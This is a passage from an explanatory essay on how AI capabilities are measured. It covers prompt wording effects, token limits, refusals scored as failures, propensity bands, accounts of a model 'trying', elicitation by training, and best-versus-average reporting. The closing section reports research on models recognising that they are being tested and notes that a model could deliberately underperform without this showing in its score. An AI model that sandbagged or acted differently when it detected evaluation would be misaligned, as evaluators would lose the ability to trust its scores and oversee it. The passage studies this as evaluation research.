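The report compares these figures with a guessing rate of 25% and finds that the first is not significantly better. That comparison is too harsh, because the 25% applies only to a guesser that repeats the same guess every time. A guesser that guessed anew on each attempt would pass almost no questions by any of these standards.

Removing the instruction on how to format the answer lowered GPT-4o's score by nearly 9 points under the strictest standard but made no significant difference under the loosest. The instruction seems to have made correct answers more consistent without changing which questions the model usually got right.

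Replacing "please" with "I order you to" had no significant effect on GPT-4o's overall score, but it changed the success rate on one question by 61 percentage points and on another by 63 in the opposite direction. With 100 attempts per wording, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. They cancelled out in the average, so a test that uses one wording might give a fair overall score but misleading results on particular questions.

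#### Budgets and refusals

Reasoning models need enough tokens to write out their reasoning. Belotti and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including hidden reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong. Under this limit, GPT-5 and o3 solved none of their 20 small Sudoku puzzles, while the newer GPT-5.2 solved 85%. The older models may have run out of tokens, so their scores of zero do not show that they couldn't solve the puzzles. Tools and interfaces can lower scores in the same way, as they did in the robot tests.

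Refusals also count as failures on most tests. A model that refuses to answer a chemistry question because it looks dangerous gets the same mark as one with no knowledge of chemistry. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends not treating any single failure as a lack of capability, because the cause could also be an unlucky output, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

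### When a tendency can be too strong or too weak

More of a capability should never make success less likely. But more keenness can, as the monkeys with the raisins showed, and the same is true of many tendencies in software. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item an ideal band with a lower and an upper limit:

chance of success = scaling factor × S(slope × (propensity − lower limit)) × S(slope × (upper limit − propensity))

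S is the curve from the Rasch model. The scaling factor makes success certain in the middle of the band, and the chance of success falls to roughly half at each limit.

One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A very reckless system would choose the third, and a cautious one would choose the first. On a scale where higher numbers mean more caution, the band in which systems tend to choose the second option runs from −3 to 1. If the basic slope is 1, a system at −1 always chooses it, one at 1 does so about half the time, and one at 2 only about 17% of the time, though all three may be equally good at arithmetic.

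Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether such ratings help predict which questions a model will get right. They added ratings for three propensities to ADeLe's 18 demand ratings and made predictions for 12 models. On unseen benchmarks, AUROC, which measures how well predictions separate correct answers from incorrect ones, rose by 0.019 on average and improved for 10 of the 12 models. They detected no gain on new questions from familiar benchmarks.

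Propensities therefore explain little of success on ordinary test questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect them to matter more in long tasks and social situations. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides rubrics and items for studying more propensities.

### What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

On a long-standing philosophical analysis of ability, a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this to AI. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The conditions include the prompt and the way the software samples an answer.

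"Trying" has a thin meaning here and implies no feelings or will. A model tries to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. Harding and Sharadin propose a test with two parts:

1. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task.
2. The output should stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked "What is 23 plus 34?" If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. Now suppose the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question. The answer will still be 57 when 23 becomes 24, because the model is following that instruction instead of adding, so its correct answer to the original question is not evidence that it can add.

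To measure a capability, Harding and Sharadin would run many items under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test of trying, and calculate the success rate on the rest. This separates two ways a prompt can help. A few solved examples can get the model to attempt the right task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes the model more likely to succeed when it is already attempting that task. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries, so the capability may remain.

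#### Objections

Discarding outputs that don't count as attempts can hide incompetence. Suppose a model answers 100 sums. It gets 40 right however the tester words them, but its answers to the other 60 change with the wording. The test classifies those 60 as cases of not trying and discards them, which leaves a perfect score of 40 out of 40. Yet the answers may be inconsistent because the model adds badly. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as more outputs are discarded, but the score would still be wrong. Testers would need separate evidence that the model tried, such as written working that adds the right numbers.

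A well-known objection concerns subjects that can't try. If training made a model refuse to write hate speech whatever the prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin note that one possible repair is to require some other action that is open to the model and would lead to the result. They also distinguish what a model can do in general from what it can do where people use it. A perfect content filter would remove only the second ability.

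It is also unclear whether "trying" can apply to things that aren't agents. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability vs. control*, points out that most proposed replacements, such as wanting or intending, have the same problem. One alternative is to ask what a system does under suitable test conditions. That covers more cases but may predict less about what the system can do.

Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't always settle what a model is trying to do, and suggest examining its internal workings. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods for finding beliefs, desires or intentions inside models are too fragile. They hold that researchers who look inside a model still need evidence from its behaviour.

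Harding and Sharadin leave open how best to test whether agents trained on rewards are trying. A similar test could work in the corridor example. If the agent is trying to reach the ball, its path should change when the ball is moved but not when the walls are repainted.

### Does training reveal a capability or add one?

*Elicitation* means using prompts, tools, computing resources or further training to get a system to show what it can do. Training is the most ambiguous of these because it changes the model and may teach it the ability being tested. Experimenters face a similar problem with animals, since letting a monkey get used to an apparatus makes a test fairer, but teaching it the solution invalidates the result.

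Harding and Sharadin treat a model that has been trained further as a new model. They add that if a capability appears after very little further training, compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. The amount of training needed could even measure how hard the capability is to elicit. They don't say how small that amount has to be to count as evidence.

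The content of the training examples also matters. Suppose a model fails a chemistry test because it rambles, and its developer trains it on 50 short answers about history. If it then passes the chemistry test, the training can't have taught it the chemistry. If the developer had instead used 50,000 chemistry problems, the same improvement could come from new knowledge.

Another clue is how often the model succeeded before training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks into those where a model's chance of success is practically zero, those where it succeeds reliably, and those in between. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises that 1% to 80%, it has made an occasional success reliable. If the model failed 10,000 times in a row before training, its chance per attempt was probably below 0.03%,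 and training more likely added a new skill.

These early successes have to beat guessing. On a question with four options, a random guesser is almost certain to be right at least once in 100 attempts. Harding and Sharadin make the same point with an imaginary program that picks every word fragment at random. The program could produce any answer, but that gives it no interesting abilities.

### Should testers report the average or the best result?

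One way to handle prompts is to adapt the trait-state model that Bohn and colleagues used for apes. A tester could treat each prompt like a day of testing and separate an AI system's usual level from the effect of the prompt.

Take two invented models that answer the same items, all at demand level 3, with three prompts. The Rasch formula turns each success rate into a capability level:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Best |
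|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, success rate | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Model A, capability | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Model B, success rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B, capability | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The models have the same average success rate, but a tester who used only one prompt could place Model A almost a full level below or a full level above Model B. With 100 items per prompt, each success rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so Model A's results differ too much across prompts to be mostly luck.

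Anyone can reuse a model's best prompt, but nobody can bring back an ape's best day, so 80% is the better answer if the aim is to find out what Model A can do. If the aim is to predict what ordinary users will get, the average is better, provided that the prompts resemble what those users write. The trait in a model depends on which prompts the tester chose, whereas in an ape it is an average over days that the tester didn't choose.

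Harding and Sharadin favour testing each model under its best conditions, even if this means different prompts for different models. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, instead gave every model the same prompts because it treated prompts as part of the user's behaviour. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things.

Reporting the best result also inflates the score by chance. Suppose ten prompts each give a 60% chance of success on every item. On 100 items, the best of the ten will score about 67% on average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) examines how such noise can change how prompts rank. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting the score on another.

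Choosing the best prompt separately for each item is worse still. Model A would score at least 80%, and could reach 100% if it succeeded on different items with different prompts. But a user can't do this without already knowing which answers are right.

A model that fails every item with every prompt is perfectly stable, so stability alone isn't a sign of ability. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore also measures variation on just the items that a model solves with at least one prompt. Reporting this variation together with the average and the best result would give a reader more information than any one of them alone.

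### When the model recognises the test

A marmoset may react to the experimenter as well as to the task, and language models can react to signs that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect such signs, warns that these reactions can make a score too high or too low. For instance, a model might reason more carefully about a question in an exam format than about the same question from an ordinary user. A model could also underperform deliberately, and no one could tell from its score alone.

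Developers have reported that their own models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but notes that the companies use different measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic report that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

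*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also examined the internal activity of six models. In each, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. The models therefore process the two kinds of prompt differently, but that might partly be because the prompts differ in style or subject.

Recognising a test also doesn't have to change the result. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Another study from that year found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. To check whether recognition affects capability scores, testers could present the same items both as an exam and as ordinary requests. But rewording alone can change an answer,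 so they would also need to compare several wordings of each kind.
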